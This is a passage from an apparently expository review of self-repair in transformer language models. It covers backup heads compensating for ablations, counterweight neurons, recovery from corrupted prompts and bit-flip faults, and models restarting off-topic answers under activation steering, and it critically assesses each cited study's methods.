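Removing a head that pointed the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, rescaling the original logit adds 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled direct effect subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

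Freezing parts of the network during an ablation distinguishes between rescaling, compensation and redundancy. Holding the normalisation factors at their original values prevents rescaling. Holding a later component's output at its original value prevents the component from responding to the ablation but preserves what it already contributed. If freezing the component makes the damage worse, it was compensating, and if freezing makes no difference, any help it gave was redundancy.

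*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of freezing on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. For the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads write the name "Mary". Removing these heads reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57, so their response was real compensation. When the normalisation factors were frozen instead, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

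The response was also specific to the missing heads. Gong and colleagues ranked all the other heads by how much more their removal mattered after the first three were removed. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40.

### Compensation as a standing response

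Self-repair can come from a component that was already active, as well as from a backup that activates only when another component fails. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of MLP neurons that behave this way, though the neurons differed between prompts.

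In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether compensation switches on or is always present. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the difference between true and false statements. The researchers varied the values of these neurons gradually. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron keeps its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it takes its value for the opposite statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ its value is halfway between the two.

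A component that switches on would contribute the same amount until $\lambda$ crossed some threshold. Most contributions instead followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Lines fitted to the contributions at $\lambda = 1$, 0 and −1 predicted those at $\pm\tfrac12$ with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, so their support for the right answer rose as the original signal weakened. In the cases checked, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response.

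This compensation is an ordinary negative response to an earlier layer, much as blocks oppose rounding errors. It needs no threshold, unlike the proposed correction of interference between features. Ahmad and colleagues call the components "counterweights", but a component with a negative slope did not necessarily oppose the answer originally. For example, a component with an own value of 1.2 and a slope of −0.6 supports the answer throughout, as its contribution rises from 0.6 to 1.2 when $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0. The combined contribution of the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small was also positive at the start. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose components because they write words related to truth, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

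Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair could be a by-product of iterative inference, in which each layer improves on the current prediction. If one head fails to perform a function, a later head with the same ability can perform it instead. They found heads that contribute less when their own output is already in the residual stream, which fits this idea. However, heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to be repaired.

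### Recovery from damaged prompts

Recovery is equally difficult to separate from redundancy when the prompt itself is damaged. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelt words in prompts for five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also corrupted number sequences for small attention-only transformers trained only on clean sequences. They count a prompt as repaired if the model still answers correctly, so their count includes prompts whose missing words were unnecessary.

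Restoring clean activations at the corrupted positions had the largest effect in early layers. In later layers, restoring the other positions mattered more, and in the final layers almost only the last position mattered. Garg and Beck describe this shift as a two-phase repair process, but any transformer that moves information to the last token would show it.

Garg and Beck moved the last token's activation from its clean value towards its corrupted one and measured how far the logit departed from the gradient's linear prediction. A quarter of the way along, the departure was about twice as large for failed prompts as for repaired ones, and at the end it was about four times as large. They attribute this growing ratio to curvature, but a purely quadratic response would keep the ratio constant, because both departures would grow with the square of the step. The growth implies a sharper change,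 as if the failed prompts had crossed a plateau boundary.

### Bit flips in early and late layers

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, simulated hardware faults by flipping single bits in three language models. Without faults, Phi-3.5-mini answered 85.2% of the science questions in the ARC benchmark correctly. When a fault occurred while the model was producing its first answer token, accuracy fell to between 81.3% and 82.2% if the fault was in one of the first 29 blocks, and to between 80.2% and 80.4% if it was in one of the last three. They conclude that transformer layers naturally correct errors and that faults near the end leave too few layers to do so.

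The measurements support only part of this explanation. Early and middle faults reduced accuracy by 3.0 to 3.9 percentage points and late ones by 4.8 to 5.0, so the earlier faults did roughly 60% to 80% as much damage. If every layer removed some of the error, a fault in the first block should be much less harmful than one in the 29th, which has only three blocks after it. But accuracy varied by less than one point across those 29 blocks. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, not activations, so they could not see whether the errors shrank.

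Another explanation is that later blocks could use attention to read the same information again from earlier tokens. These faults occurred only while the model was processing the last token of the prompt, so the stored results for all earlier tokens were intact. A fault near the final block left little opportunity to reread them.

Many flips are also too small to need correcting. In the models' 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit changes a number by at most about 0.1%, whereas flipping bit 14 turns 0.5 into 32,768. Flipping bit 14 while Phi processed the prompt lowered its accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 62.8%. If all 16 bits are equally likely to flip, this bit alone lowers average accuracy by 1.3 points, which matches the total average loss from such faults at that stage.

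Huang and colleagues also propose that matrices that expand a vector dilute errors, while matrices that shrink it concentrate them. Consistent with this, faults in the MLP's expanding matrix did the least harm, and faults in its shrinking matrix did the most. But they ran this test only in the last block, where no later block could correct the errors. The shrinking matrix also writes directly to the residual stream, which could be another reason its faults did the most harm.

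### Returning to the topic under steering

During generation, one changed token can make two runs diverge, but the model can also detect an error in the text it has already generated. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability. While a model answered, they added the direction of an unrelated SAE feature to its residual stream at every token. They set the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response wherever the answering model explicitly started again and scored each attempt separately.

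Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. In about half of these, the last attempt was better than the first, for a recovery rate of 3.8% across all responses. In one case, steering with a feature for body positions led the model to explain probability through standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still active.

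The recovery rate was below 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and for three Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Size may not explain these low rates, since the models also differ in architecture and training. McKenzie and colleagues also steered the largest model 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% for the others, because recovery was clearer there.

Steering caused the restarts, since none occurred in 7,892 responses without it. Vectors derived from Wikipedia articles also gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect is not specific to SAE features.

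McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model has to detect the steering itself by giving an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer. The copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. In comparable runs with steering throughout, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of these restarts improved the answer. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes a restart less likely to succeed.

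Another control tested why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 with no prior text and 30.4 after a relevant passage the researchers supplied. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that relevant context explains about half of the improvement and leave the rest unexplained. Selection could explain some of it. They count a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher, so the experiment compares text selected for its higher score with new, unselected continuations. Generating several new continuations from each correction would remove this advantage.

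They also looked for SAE features involved in the restarts. Switching off 26 candidates lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%. On 20 new questions, recoveries fell from 12 in 239 responses to between 7 and 9, but these counts are too small to confirm the effect. Roughly half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so the set is not a simple detector of digressions.

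It is easy to make models start again more often. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart to 31.7%, and about half of the restarts still succeeded. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction also produced more restarts but did not improve their success rate.

These rates count only recoveries announced in the model's output. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that also looked for silent returns to the topic, but a human rater gave its highest-scoring examples an average of only 3.3 out of 10. The rate of unannounced recovery is therefore unknown.
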